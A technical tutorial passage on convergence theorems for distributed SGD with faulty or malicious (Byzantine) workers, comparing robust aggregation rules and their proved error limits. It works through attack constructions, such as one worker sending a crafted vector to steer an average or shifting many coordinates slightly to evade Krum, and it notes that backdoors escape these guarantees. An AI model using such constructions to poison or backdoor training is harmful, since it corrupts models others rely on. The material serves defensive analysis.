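# Convergence guarantees for stochastic gradient descent with faulty or malicious workers: how to check what they cover

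## What a convergence theorem promises when some workers are faulty

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A model has adjustable numbers called parameters, which we write as a vector $x$. The loss $f(x)$ measures how badly the model does on its training data, and the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At each step, SGD estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Large models need more computation than one machine can supply, so the work is shared among many machines, called workers. Each worker computes a gradient estimate, and a server combines the estimates and updates the model.

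Some of these machines will fail. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training for Llama 3 405B, a language model trained on 16,384 processors. Operators can see an interruption and restart the run from a saved copy. Silent data corruption is harder to notice. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes how a hardware fault produces an incorrect result with no error signal, and the wrong value then passes through the gradients into the parameters. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that such faults can resemble harmless numerical noise, but can also cause spikes in the loss or lasting deviations in the parameters. When outsiders supply the machines, some workers may also be malicious. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter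 language model over the internet with contributors whom nobody had approved in advance.

A family of theorems covers all of these causes by assuming that a faulty or malicious worker may send anything. Such a worker is called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing, and a worker that follows the protocol is called honest. Under these theorems, training still converges, in a sense that needs careful interpretation, if the server combines the vectors by a suitable rule and several other conditions hold.

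### The round and its assumptions

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes the usual setup. Of $n$ workers, $b$ are Byzantine and $h = n - b$ are honest, so the Byzantine fraction is $\delta = b/n$. In each synchronous round, the server sends the current parameters to every worker. Each honest worker computes a stochastic gradient at those parameters and sends it back, while each Byzantine worker can send any vector. After receiving all $n$ vectors, the server combines them into one update using a function called an aggregation rule. It then subtracts $\gamma$ times this update from the parameters, where $\gamma$ is the step size.

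The loss $f$ in these theorems is the average loss of the honest workers only, since the data on a Byzantine machine may be worthless. Almost all of the theorems make the same three assumptions about $f$ and its gradients.

- The loss is $L$-smooth: $\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le L\|x - y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. The gradient cannot change abruptly over a short step. The loss also never falls below some value $f^*$.
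- Honest gradients are unbiased. In the simplest case all honest workers draw from the same data, and each one's stochastic gradient equals $\nabla f(x)$ on average, independently of the others.
- The gradient variance is at most $\sigma^2$: the expected squared distance between an honest stochastic gradient and the true one does not exceed this number.

A fourth assumption is that the operator knows an upper bound on $b$ that is smaller than $n/2$. This bound must come from outside the theorem, for instance from knowing who owns the machines. If more than half of the workers are faulty, no rule can help, because the server cannot tell which of two groups is honest.

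Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, add that the set of Byzantine workers must stay the same throughout. They show that no algorithm can converge to the optimum if a different group may turn Byzantine in each round. Every machine that ever fails therefore counts towards $b$, so an intermittent hardware fault that moves between machines quickly reaches the limit. They also point out that one participant may pose as several, and suggest registering all participants beforehand.

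Byzantine workers may see the honest workers' vectors before choosing their own, and they may coordinate. The server is assumed to be honest.

These conditions exclude some real runs from at least the basic theorems. In the Covenant-72B run, a contributor takes 30 steps with AdamW, a relative of SGD that rescales each coordinate, and then sends a compressed version of the total change. This message is not an unbiased estimate of the gradient at the contributor's starting parameters. The run that Avraham and colleagues describe had no fixed membership, and they counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days.

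To show the sizes involved, suppose 5 of 25 workers are faulty, so that $n = 25$, $b = 5$, $h = 20$ and $\delta = 0.2$. Karimireddy and colleagues use the same split in most of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Let $L = 1$, the initial loss gap $f(x_0) - f^* = 2$, $\sigma^2 = 4$, and the number of training rounds $T = 10{,}000$. The last four values are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic.

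### One worker can steer a plain average

Ordinary distributed SGD averages the vectors. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this fails with a single Byzantine worker. Let the workers send $V_1, \dots, V_n$, let worker $n$ be Byzantine, and let $U$ be any vector it wants the server to use. It sends

$$V_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i + nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i\Big) = U.$$

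The same trick works against any weighted average that gives the Byzantine worker a nonzero weight. The server could set that weight to zero only if it could identify the Byzantine worker.

Suppose that 24 of the 25 workers send the same gradient $g$. To reverse the update, so that $U = -g$, the last worker has to send $-25g - 24g = -49g$. A worker that cannot see the others' vectors cannot control the update this precisely, but it can still ruin the run by sending any sufficiently long vector. The damage can also be accidental. If a hardware fault puts one "not a number" value into one worker's vector, the average is also "not a number" in that coordinate.

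A vector 49 times as long as the others is easy to notice, and practical systems guard against it. Lidin and colleagues rescale workers' vectors relative to their median length before averaging, so that no worker dominates through length alone. An attacker can still choose its vector's direction, so a robust aggregation rule has to limit the damage from that choice too.

### How an error in the update enters the bound

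Whatever rule the server uses, its output differs from the true gradient by some error. Call the error in round $t$ $e_t$, so that the server's step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma u_t, \qquad u_t = \nabla f(x_t) + e_t.$$

Smoothness gives an upper limit on the loss after the step:

$$f(x_{t+1}) \le f(x_t) - \gamma\langle \nabla f(x_t), u_t\rangle + \frac{L\gamma^2}{2}\|u_t\|^2.$$

For any two vectors, $2\langle a, c\rangle = \|a\|^2 + \|c\|^2 - \|a - c\|^2$. With $a = \nabla f(x_t)$ and $c = u_t$, the difference $a - c$ is $-e_t$, and the limit becomes

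$$f(x_{t+1}) \le f(x_t) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|e_t\|^2 - \frac{\gamma}{2}(1 - \gamma L)\|u_t\|^2.$$

*A Short Note of PAGE* (Li, 2021) states this inequality, in slightly different notation, for any update vector. If $\gamma \le 1/L$, the last term never raises the bound, so it can be dropped. The remaining inequality guarantees that a round lowers the loss as long as the error is shorter than the true gradient.

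Now add up the inequality over $T$ rounds. The losses cancel in pairs except for the first and the last, and the last is at least $f^*$. Dividing by $\gamma T/2$ gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\,(f(x_0) - f^*)}{\gamma T} \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|e_t\|^2 .$$

The derivation requires no assumptions about $e_t$, so the inequality holds whether $e_t$ is random or chosen by an adversary, even if it depends on everything that happened before.

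In the example, with $\gamma = 1$, the first term on the right is $4/10{,}000 = 0.0004$. If the squared error is 0.01 in every round, the bound is 0.0104, and a run a hundred times as long would lower it only to 0.010004. The 0.01 that does not shrink is the error floor. With a single round and no error, the inequality shows that the squared gradient at the starting point is at most 4, so a theorem whose bound is above 4 in this example guarantees nothing that the untrained model does not already satisfy.

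This simple form is too pessimistic about honest noise. If all 25 workers were honest, the average of their gradients would have an expected squared error of at most $4/25 = 0.16$, and the inequality would give 0.1604 however long the training. Honest noise has mean zero, though, so over many rounds it largely cancels. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, split the error into zero-mean noise and a systematic part, the bias. If the noise has variance at most $s^2$ and the squared bias is at most $\zeta^2$, their bound on the average expected squared gradient reads, in the simplest case,

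$$\frac{2\,(f(x_0) - f^*)}{\gamma T} + \gamma L s^2 + \zeta^2 .$$

Small step sizes reduce the middle term. With $s^2 = 0.16$, no bias and $\gamma = 0.05$, the first two terms are 0.008 each and the bound is 0.016, a tenth of the earlier figure. If the server could identify the 5 faulty workers and average the other 20, $s^2$ would be 0.2 and the best bound about 0.018. Losing five workers therefore raises the bound only slightly, and the larger increase comes from not knowing which five are faulty.

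No choice of step size and no tighter proof can remove the $\zeta^2$ term, and an attacker who pushes in the same direction every round contributes this kind of error. If the error is a constant vector $e$, the update is zero wherever $\nabla f(x) = -e$. A model that reaches such a point stays there, and its squared gradient norm is $\|e\|^2$. Ajalloeian and Stich use this construction to show that their floor is tight.

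The further assumptions in a Byzantine convergence theorem, about the aggregation rule, the differences in data, delay or the attacker's access to data, all bear on how large the error can be and who controls it. Who controls the error matters as much as its size. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a study of faulty machines taken from a production fleet, found that within one optimizer step the corruption in the gradients was small relative to the true gradient. Nobody chose the direction of that corruption, but an attacker limited to errors of the same size would choose the direction in every round.

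Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, give this view a general form. They show that a robust rule, applied to exact honest gradients whose differences are limited, yields an update with squared error at most $\zeta^2 + \alpha\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. Moving the second term to the left side of the convergence inequality divides the bound by $1 - \alpha$, so the bound doubles at $\alpha = 0.5$ and there is no guarantee at $\alpha = 1$. For strongly convex losses, which curve upward everywhere, they recover the best possible error floor up to a constant factor, so little is lost by ignoring where the error came from. They note an exception for noisy gradients, where the server needs to track each worker's identity over time to reach the best floor.

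Published theorems have the same structure. Ruan and colleagues bound the average squared gradient by a term proportional to $(f(x_0) - f^*)/(\gamma T)$, a noise term proportional to $\gamma L\sigma^2/h$, and a remainder that contains neither $\gamma$ nor $T$. The effect of Byzantine workers appears in the remainder. Such a term remains even under weaker assumptions on the loss. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) lets the smoothness constant grow with the gradient, and its bound still has an irreducible term.

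### A small gradient, a good model and a clean model

The theorems guarantee that the gradient of the honest workers' loss is small on average over the rounds, or equivalently for a round picked at random. The final model may have a larger gradient. Under these theorems, training approaches a stationary point, a model at which the gradient is zero, but that point may be a saddle of the loss instead of a minimum.

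If the error is large enough, the loss can grow without limit even though the theorem still holds. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example with one parameter. The loss is $|x|$ when $|x| > 1$ and $(x^2 + 1)/2$ otherwise, and the error always subtracts 2 from the gradient. When $x > 1$, the true gradient is 1 but the server receives $-1$, so every step increases $x$ and the loss. Here too $L = 1$, and a start at $x = 2.5$ has a loss gap of 2. With $\gamma = 1$, the loss after 10,000 rounds is 10,002.5. The squared gradient is 1 throughout, well below the theorem's bound of 4.0004.

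Some theorems exclude this by assuming the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,(f(x) - f^*)$ for some $\mu > 0$, under which a small gradient implies a loss close to its minimum $f^*$. Ruan and colleagues prove a version of their result under this condition. It rules out saddle points, so it is a strong assumption for a neural network.

A bound on the training gradient does not guarantee good performance on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) studies the generalization error, the gap between performance on the training data and on new data. It proves that, for a specially constructed problem with a smooth convex loss, a Byzantine attack can make this gap larger than any data poisoning attack can. A data poisoning attack changes the training data but leaves the gradient computation honest.

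Convergence also does not rule out a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger chosen by the attacker. If the honest workers' data contain no such inputs, their loss does not measure how the model responds to them, so the gradient can be zero whatever that response is. Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoor attacks "orthogonal" to the attacks their theorem covers and describe them as an open challenge.

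## Checking the aggregation rule: how far one update can be moved

The error floor depends first on how far Byzantine workers can push the server's update away from the average of the honest vectors. If the server takes a plain average, there is no limit. Robust aggregation rules are meant to have bounded influence, meaning that Byzantine workers can move one update only by a limited amount, whatever they send. Checking whether a theorem covers a run requires knowing which rule the server uses and how large the proved limit is for that rule. Several published limits are too large to give a useful guarantee.

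### Five rules applied to five numbers

Most theorems concern one of the following rules.

- The coordinate-wise median takes each coordinate in turn and returns the middle one of the $n$ received values.
- The trimmed mean also treats each coordinate separately. It discards the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest values and averages the rest.
- The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all received vectors. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median.
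- Krum returns one of the received vectors. It gives each vector a score, the sum of the squared distances to its $n - b - 2$ nearest neighbours, and picks the vector with the lowest score. It requires $n > 2b + 2$.
- Centred clipping starts from a guess $v$, usually the previous round's output. It shortens each difference $x_i - v$ to at most a chosen length $\tau$, and adds the average of the shortened differences to $v$. The server can repeat this step.

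Krum counts only near neighbours because, as Blanchard and colleagues explain, two Byzantine workers could cooperate to defeat a score that included all vectors. One would send a very distant vector, which would drag the average of all the vectors away from the honest ones, and the other would send that average. The server would choose the average because it has the smallest total squared distance to all the vectors.

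Suppose four honest workers send the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, whose average is 4, and one Byzantine worker sends 100. The plain average of all five is 23.2, and the median is 3. The trimmed mean discards 1 and 100 and returns $(2 + 3 + 10)/3 = 5$. Krum scores each number using its $5 - 1 - 2 = 2$ nearest neighbours. The number 2 has a score of $1 + 1 = 2$, the numbers 1 and 3 have scores of 5, and 10 and 100 have much higher scores, so Krum returns 2. For centred clipping, let the guess be 3 and $\tau = 2$. The differences from the guess, $-2, -1, 0, 7, 97$, are clipped to $-2, -1, 0, 2, 2$. Their average is 0.2, so the output is 3.2.

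Now let the Byzantine worker send 1 instead of 100.

| Rule | Output if the fifth worker sends 100 | Output if it sends 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 23.2 | 3.4 |
| Median | 3 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 5 | 2 |
| Krum | 2 | 1 |
| Centred clipping, one step | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Every robust rule now gives a result further from the honest average of 4 than before. The honest value 10 looks like the outlier, and the Byzantine value looks ordinary. A skilled attacker therefore sends vectors that resemble the honest ones, and the damage it can do depends on how widely the honest vectors are spread.

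Centred clipping also depends on its guess. If the guess had been 50, one step with $\tau = 2$ would have moved it only to 48.8 if the fifth worker sent 100, and to 48 if that worker sent 1.

### The robustness coefficient

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, turned this dependence on spread into a definition. An aggregation rule $A$ is $(b, \kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any group $H$ of $h = n - b$ of them,

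$$\|A(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_H\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i \in H}\|x_i - \bar{x}_H\|^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_H$ is the average of the group. The right side without $\kappa$ is the spread of the honest vectors, and $\kappa$ is the robustness coefficient. The inequality must hold for every group of this size, because the server does not know which one is honest. If the honest vectors are all identical, the spread is zero and the rule has to return their common value exactly. When honest workers hold the same data and compute exact gradients, any finite $\kappa$ is therefore enough for convergence to a stationary point.

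No rule can make $\kappa$ smaller than $b/(n - 2b)$. To see why, suppose that 20 of 25 workers send 0, the other 5 send 1, and $b = 5$. The 20 zeros may be the honest group, in which case their spread is 0 and the rule must return 0. But the honest group may instead be the 5 ones and 15 of the zeros. Its average is then 0.25, so the squared error of returning 0 is 0.0625, and its spread is 0.1875. The ratio is 1/3, which equals $b/(n - 2b)$. With 11 Byzantine workers the lower bound rises to 11/3, and with 12, the most that any rule can tolerate among 25 workers, it rises to 12.

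Allouah and colleagues also proved upper limits for particular rules. With $r = b/(n - 2b)$, the coefficient is at most $6r(1 + r)$ for the trimmed mean and $4(1 + r)^2$ for both medians. It is at most $6(1 + r)$ for a variant of Krum that leaves out the $b$ farthest vectors in each score, where the original leaves out $b + 1$. For 25 workers, the formulas give these values:

| Byzantine workers | Lower bound for any rule | Trimmed mean | Either median | Krum variant |
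|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 11 | 3.67 | 103 | 87 | 28 |
| 12 | 12 | 936 | 676 | 78 |

If the server picked one honest worker at random and used only its vector, the squared error would on average equal the spread, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1. The server cannot do this because it does not know which workers are honest, but the result is a useful baseline. A coefficient above 1 means that the other 19 honest workers have not improved the guarantee. In the table, only the trimmed mean with 2 Byzantine workers has a coefficient below 1.

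These numbers come from the proofs, and the true worst case may be milder, though not by much for the medians and Krum. Suppose 12 honest workers send $-1$, 12 send $+1$, and a single Byzantine worker sends $+1$. The honest average is 0 and the spread is 1. Both medians and Krum return $+1$, so their coefficient is at least 1 with only one faulty worker in 25. The trimmed mean discards one value at each end and returns 1/23, a squared error of about 0.002. The trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks in proportion to $b/n$ when few workers are faulty, which is the best any rule can do up to a constant factor.

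In the running example, with $\sigma^2 = 4$ and 20 honest workers, the expected spread of fresh gradients is at most $4 \times 19/20 = 3.8$. The trimmed mean's coefficient of 2.67 allows a squared error of about 10.1, but the squared gradient is at most 4 even before training starts. A rule with the lowest possible coefficient, 1/3, would still allow about 1.3. The guarantee becomes informative only if the honest vectors lie closer together, for instance because each worker sends a running average of its past gradients.

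Proved coefficients are also a poor guide to which rule works best in practice. Allouah and colleagues propose a preliminary step, nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with the average of its $n - b$ nearest vectors, itself included. If a rule has coefficient $\kappa$ without mixing, its coefficient with mixing is at most $\frac{8b}{n - b}(\kappa + 1)$. With 5 of 25 workers faulty, this bound is $2(\kappa + 1)$, more than twice the original value, so the bound guarantees an improvement only when fewer workers are faulty. In their experiments, they trained image classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 4 of 17 workers Byzantine and very different data on each worker. For the coordinate-wise median, the formula gives a coefficient of 8.3 in this setting without mixing and 23 with it, yet mixing raised the best accuracy during training from 19% to 75%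 under the most damaging of five attacks. For the trimmed mean, accuracy rose from 27% to 79%.

Ruan and colleagues note that some defences give each worker a trust score, typically by comparing its updates with clean data held by the server. A theorem about $(b, \kappa)$-robust rules does not apply to these defences.

### Krum's condition on the noise

Older theorems use a different kind of condition, and one can satisfy it on paper while a real run violates it from the first round. For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues require the true gradient to be longer than a multiple of the noise:

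$$\|\nabla f(x)\| > \eta\,\sigma, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{2\left(n - b + \frac{b(n - b - 2) + b^2(n - b - 1)}{n - 2b - 2}\right)}.$$

They write $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ for what is $\sigma$ here, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With $n = 25$ and $b = 5$, the fraction is $(90 + 475)/13 \approx 43.5$, so $\eta = \sqrt{2 \times 63.5} \approx 11.3$. Even with $b = 0$, $\eta$ is about 7.1, and with $b = 11$ it is about 59.

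The condition ensures that Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the right direction. The proof shows that the expected output lies within $\eta\sigma$ of the true gradient. If the gradient is longer than $\eta\sigma$, the expected output must have a positive component along it, and a small enough step lowers the loss. If the gradient is shorter, the proof does not rule out an expected output that points the opposite way.

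In the running example $\sigma = 2$, so the gradient has to be longer than about 22.5, but its length at the start is at most 2. Workers can reduce the noise by computing each gradient on a larger sample, since a sample $m$ times as large divides the variance by $m$. To meet the condition at the start, they would need samples more than 127 times as large. The required sample size grows as training succeeds and the gradient shrinks. When the gradient has length 0.1, the samples must be more than 50,000 times as large, and at a stationary point no finite sample is enough unless the noise disappears.

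Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient converges to zero if the condition holds everywhere. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) describe this requirement as vanishing variance. For ordinary noise, Blanchard and colleagues interpret their result as convergence to a region where the gradient is at most $\eta\sigma$, since inside it the Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice. In the running example, the starting point already lies in that region, so the theorem guarantees no progress.

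Later analysis gave a much smaller constant. Blanchard and colleagues bound the squared distance between Krum's expected output and the true gradient by $\eta^2\sigma^2$, or about $127\sigma^2$ in the example. Allouah and colleagues bound the squared distance between their variant's output and the honest average by 8 times the spread, which is at most $7.6\sigma^2$ on average. Their bound also holds for gradients of any length, so it still applies when the gradient is short and leads to an error floor. But $7.6\sigma^2$ is about 30 here, still well above 4.

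### Centred clipping and a constant of 4,000

Karimireddy and colleagues, who introduced centred clipping, use another definition of robustness. Suppose that a fraction $\delta$ of the vectors is Byzantine, and that the honest vectors are independent and random, with $\mathbb{E}\|x_i - x_j\|^2 \le \rho^2$ for any two of them. A rule is a $(\delta_{\max}, c)$-robust aggregator if, whenever $\delta \le \delta_{\max}$,

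$$\mathbb{E}\|A(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_H\|^2 \le c\,\delta\rho^2.$$

The constant $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest Byzantine fraction that the rule tolerates, and $c$ measures the quality of its output. This definition limits the error only on average over random honest vectors, whereas $(b, \kappa)$-robustness limits it for any fixed list of vectors. But the error it allows is proportional to $\delta$, so the rule must return the exact average when there are no Byzantine workers. The medians and Krum do not satisfy this requirement, although their $\kappa$ is finite.

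The trimmed mean satisfies both definitions. Allouah and colleagues proved that any rule whose $\kappa$ is of order $b/n$ also meets the $(\delta_{\max}, c)$ definition. The expected spread is at most $\rho^2/2$, so $\kappa$ converts to $c = \kappa/(2\delta)$. At $\delta = 0.2$, the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ of 2.67 gives $c = 2.67/(2 \times 0.2) \approx 6.7$.

For centred clipping the proved constant is far larger. After $l$ clipping steps from a guess $v_0$, with suitable clipping lengths, Karimireddy and colleagues show that

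$$\mathbb{E}\|v_l - \bar{x}_H\|^2 \le (9.7\delta)^l \cdot 3\,\mathbb{E}\|v_0 - \bar{x}_H\|^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2 \qquad\text{for } \delta \le 0.1.$$

The first term is the effect of a poor guess. It shrinks with each step only if $9.7\delta$ is below 1, which explains the limit on $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.2$ the term would nearly double with each step.

The second term doesn't shrink as the server takes more steps, and it makes the guarantee almost empty. By assumption, the expected squared distance between two honest vectors is at most $\rho^2$, so the expected squared distance from one honest vector to the honest average is also at most $\rho^2$. The bound of $4000\delta\rho^2$ is therefore better than the bound for using one honest worker's vector only if $\delta$ is below 1/4000, meaning fewer than one worker in 4,000 is faulty. (If the honest vectors all have the same distribution,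 the squared distance from one of them to the average is typically at most $\rho^2/2$, and the threshold drops to 1/8000.) With one faulty worker out of 25, $\delta = 0.04$ and the bound is $160\rho^2$. In the running example $\rho^2 = 2\sigma^2 = 8$, so the permitted squared error is 1,280.

The experiments in the same paper use much larger Byzantine fractions. On CIFAR-10, 5 of the 25 workers were Byzantine in most tests and 11 in one, so $\delta$ was 0.2 or 0.44. Centred clipping gave the best accuracy in almost all of these tests. This is good evidence that the method works against the attacks tested, but the theorem covers none of these runs, and it would guarantee very little even with two Byzantine workers. The authors write that they did not try to optimise the constants and that both $c$ and $\delta_{\max}$ could be improved.

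Later work made more progress with other rules, such as the trimmed mean. Farhadkhani and colleagues left centred clipping out of their framework because it requires the gradient variance in advance and an initial guess with a known error, and it was unclear whether the rule met their definition. They measured each rule's error against the largest distance between two honest vectors. For the trimmed mean with 5 of 25 workers faulty, they proved that the error is at most about 2.2 times that distance in any model with at least 80 parameters. A year later, Allouah and colleagues found a coefficient that implies a limit of about 1.15 times the same distance.

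Ruan and colleagues list centred clipping among the proposed robust rules, then introduce the $(b, \kappa)$ condition, which their convergence theorem assumes. The theorem therefore covers a run with centred clipping only if someone supplies a value of $\kappa$ for that rule and the clipping length in use.

### Errors with no attacker present

A server that switches from averaging to a robust rule may lose accuracy even if every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example with an odd number of workers, each of which sends $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the true mean is 0. With 25 workers, the plain average has a variance of $1/25 = 0.04$. The median, Krum and Bulyan (which combines the other two) always return $+1$ or $-1$, so their variance is 1, the same as that of a single worker.

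In this symmetric case the errors cancel over many rounds, but a small asymmetry prevents that. If each worker sends $+1$ with probability 0.6 and $-1$ otherwise, the mean is 0.2. The median of 25 such values is $+1$ in about 85% of rounds, so it averages about 0.69. Adding workers increases the error, because the majority is more likely to be $+1$ and the median's average approaches 1.

A distribution with a single peak can cause the same problem. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the density $3x^{-4}$ for $x \ge 1$, which has a long tail of rare large values. Its mean is 1.5 but its median is $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$, and taking more samples does not close the gap. Suppose training should find this mean, and each worker's gradient is the current parameter minus a random draw from the distribution. With very many workers, a server that takes the median of their gradients would stop near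 1.26. The true gradient there is about $-0.24$, so its square levels off at about 0.058 even though no worker is faulty.

They also produced this effect in training. They made an unbalanced version of MNIST in which the first digit class supplied half of the data and each later class half as much as the one before. They shuffled the data among 16 honest workers, each of which computed its gradients on one image at a time. Gradients from images of the same class are similar, so most of the vectors in a round usually form one or two clusters, and rules based on the middle of the vectors select from those clusters. With Krum and both medians, accuracy stopped at 75% because the model learned only the two largest of the ten classes, which together made up 75% of the data. The trimmed mean and centred clipping were not limited in this way.

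Karimireddy and colleagues extended these examples to a theorem that, for some convex problems with bounded gradient variance, ordinary distributed SGD converges to the optimum but training with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum does not, however many workers there are. They suggest caution with these rules when the samples are small, the data are unbalanced or the task involves language. The rules may be adequate for standard image recognition with large samples, where the noise is close to a symmetric bell curve. Before considering attackers, an operator can check for this problem by comparing the rule's output with the plain average in a trial on trusted machines.

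### The number of parameters and Bulyan

Because neural networks have many parameters, an attacker has more room to move an update than the total distance between vectors suggests. Suppose a model has $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ parameters and the variance $\sigma^2 = 4$ is spread evenly over them. In any one coordinate, honest gradients typically differ from the true gradient by only $2/\sqrt{d} = 0.002$. These small differences add up across coordinates, so the squared distance between two honest gradients is about $2\sigma^2 = 8$.

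A Byzantine worker can send the average of the honest vectors with a number $a$ added to one coordinate. Its squared distance to each honest vector is about $4 + a^2$. If $a$ is below 2, the Byzantine vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other, so Krum selects it. The attacker can therefore move one parameter's gradient by up to 2, which is a thousand times the honest variation in that coordinate. This factor is $\sqrt{d}$, so it grows with the number of parameters.

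El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed Bulyan in a 2018 paper on the hidden vulnerability of distributed learning. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes a version with two stages. The server first runs Krum $n - 2b - 2$ times, removing the selected vector from the pool each time. Then, in each coordinate, it takes the median of the selected values and averages the $n - 4b - 2$ values closest to it. With 25 workers and $b = 5$, it selects 13 vectors and averages 3 values per coordinate. At most 5 of the 13 vectors are Byzantine, so most values in each coordinate are honest, and a value extremely far from the median does not enter the average.

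This protection requires $n \ge 4b + 3$, so 25 workers can tolerate at most 5 Byzantine ones, whereas Krum allows 11. The same paper places the same condition on gradient noise for Bulyan as for Krum, so Bulyan has the same difficulty near a stationary point. Even with a limit on each coordinate, an attacker can also shift all 1,000,000 coordinates by about 0.002, which is inconspicuous in any one of them but produces a combined shift of length about $0.002 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 2$.

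*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) compares rules by measuring the error against the largest variance of the honest vectors in any single direction. By this measure, the error limits for the two medians and the trimmed mean grow as $\sqrt{d}$, while those for the best rules do not depend on $d$. This is consistent with the coefficients $\kappa$ of Allouah and colleagues, which contain no $d$, because $\kappa$ multiplies the total variance over all directions, and that total already grows with the number of directions in which the vectors vary.

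For a small group of workers, the factor $\sqrt{d}$ overstates the difference. Twenty honest vectors can vary around their average in at most 19 independent directions, however many parameters the model has, so their total variance is at most 19 times the largest variance in any one direction. With $\kappa = 2.67$, the trimmed mean's error is therefore at most $\sqrt{2.67 \times 19} \approx 7.1$ times the standard deviation in the direction where the vectors vary most. The full $\sqrt{d}$ can appear only when the server combines more vectors than the model has parameters, or when one compares the error with the variance of the underlying distribution, as in the example with 0.002.

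Rules whose limits do not depend on $d$ usually work by filtering. A minority of vectors can shift the average far in some direction only by lying far out in that direction, which increases the variance along it. The server finds the direction of greatest variance, removes vectors that lie far from the average along it, and repeats. Earlier filters needed a threshold based on the variance of clean gradients, and their running time grew at least as $d^2$, which is impractical for large models. Lee and colleagues' method, RandEigen, approximates the direction with a randomised procedure and replaces the threshold with a test of whether the variance has stopped changing. Its running time is nearly proportional to $nd$. In their measurements, it was about 15 times as fast as an earlier filter at $d = 1{,}000$ and more than 300 times as fast above $d = 8{,}000$. Without attacks, it lowered model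 accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

Their proof assumes that fewer than 1/12 of the vectors are corrupt, which allows 2 faulty workers out of 25. In their experiments, the method remained effective with 20% corrupt, so the running example with 5 faulty workers again has support from tests but not from the theorem. Lee and colleagues add that an attacker might bias each update only slightly and still succeed over the whole run. Limiting how far one update can move does not prevent this, because small errors in a constant direction accumulate from round to round.

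## Checking how much honest workers' data differ

The calculations so far assumed that all honest workers draw from the same data. That is realistic when an operator shuffles one dataset and splits it among the workers. In federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their records, each worker has its own data and therefore its own loss. Honest vectors then differ even if every worker computes its gradient exactly. Since the error of an aggregation rule grows with the spread of the honest vectors, a theorem for this setting needs an assumption that limits these differences.

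### The average honest loss as the target

The target is still the average loss of the honest workers. With $f_i$ for the loss on worker $i$'s data and $H$ for the set of honest workers, Ruan and colleagues write it as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i \in H} f_i(x).$$

Unless all workers share the same data, $f$ depends on which workers are honest, and the server does not know which ones are. If the only worker with images of a rare class is faulty, $f$ excludes that class, and a model that ignores it can still satisfy the theorem.

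An honest worker with unusual data and a Byzantine worker that imitates one send the same messages. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, built an impossibility proof on this. A simplified version needs only one parameter $x$ and the 25 workers of the running example. In every round, workers 1 to 5 send the gradient $x - 4$, which fits the loss $\frac{1}{2}(x-4)^2$. The other 20 send $x$, which fits $\frac{1}{2}x^2$. The server knows that at most 5 workers are Byzantine, and two situations fit what it receives:

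- Workers 21 to 25 are Byzantine. The honest workers are the 5 with the unusual data and 15 others, and their average loss has its minimum at $(5 \times 4 + 15 \times 0)/20 = 1$.
- Workers 1 to 5 are Byzantine and have invented their data. The average honest loss has its minimum at 0.

Because the messages are identical, any deterministic algorithm ends at the same $x$ in both situations. The squared gradient there is $(x-1)^2$ in the first and $x^2$ in the second, and the larger of the two is always at least 0.25, with the minimum at $x = 0.5$. The gradients are already exact, so larger samples or more rounds would not help. A server that uses the trimmed mean discards the five unusual gradients and trains to $x = 0$, which is correct in the second situation but leaves a squared gradient of 1 in the first.

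### Two constants for the differences

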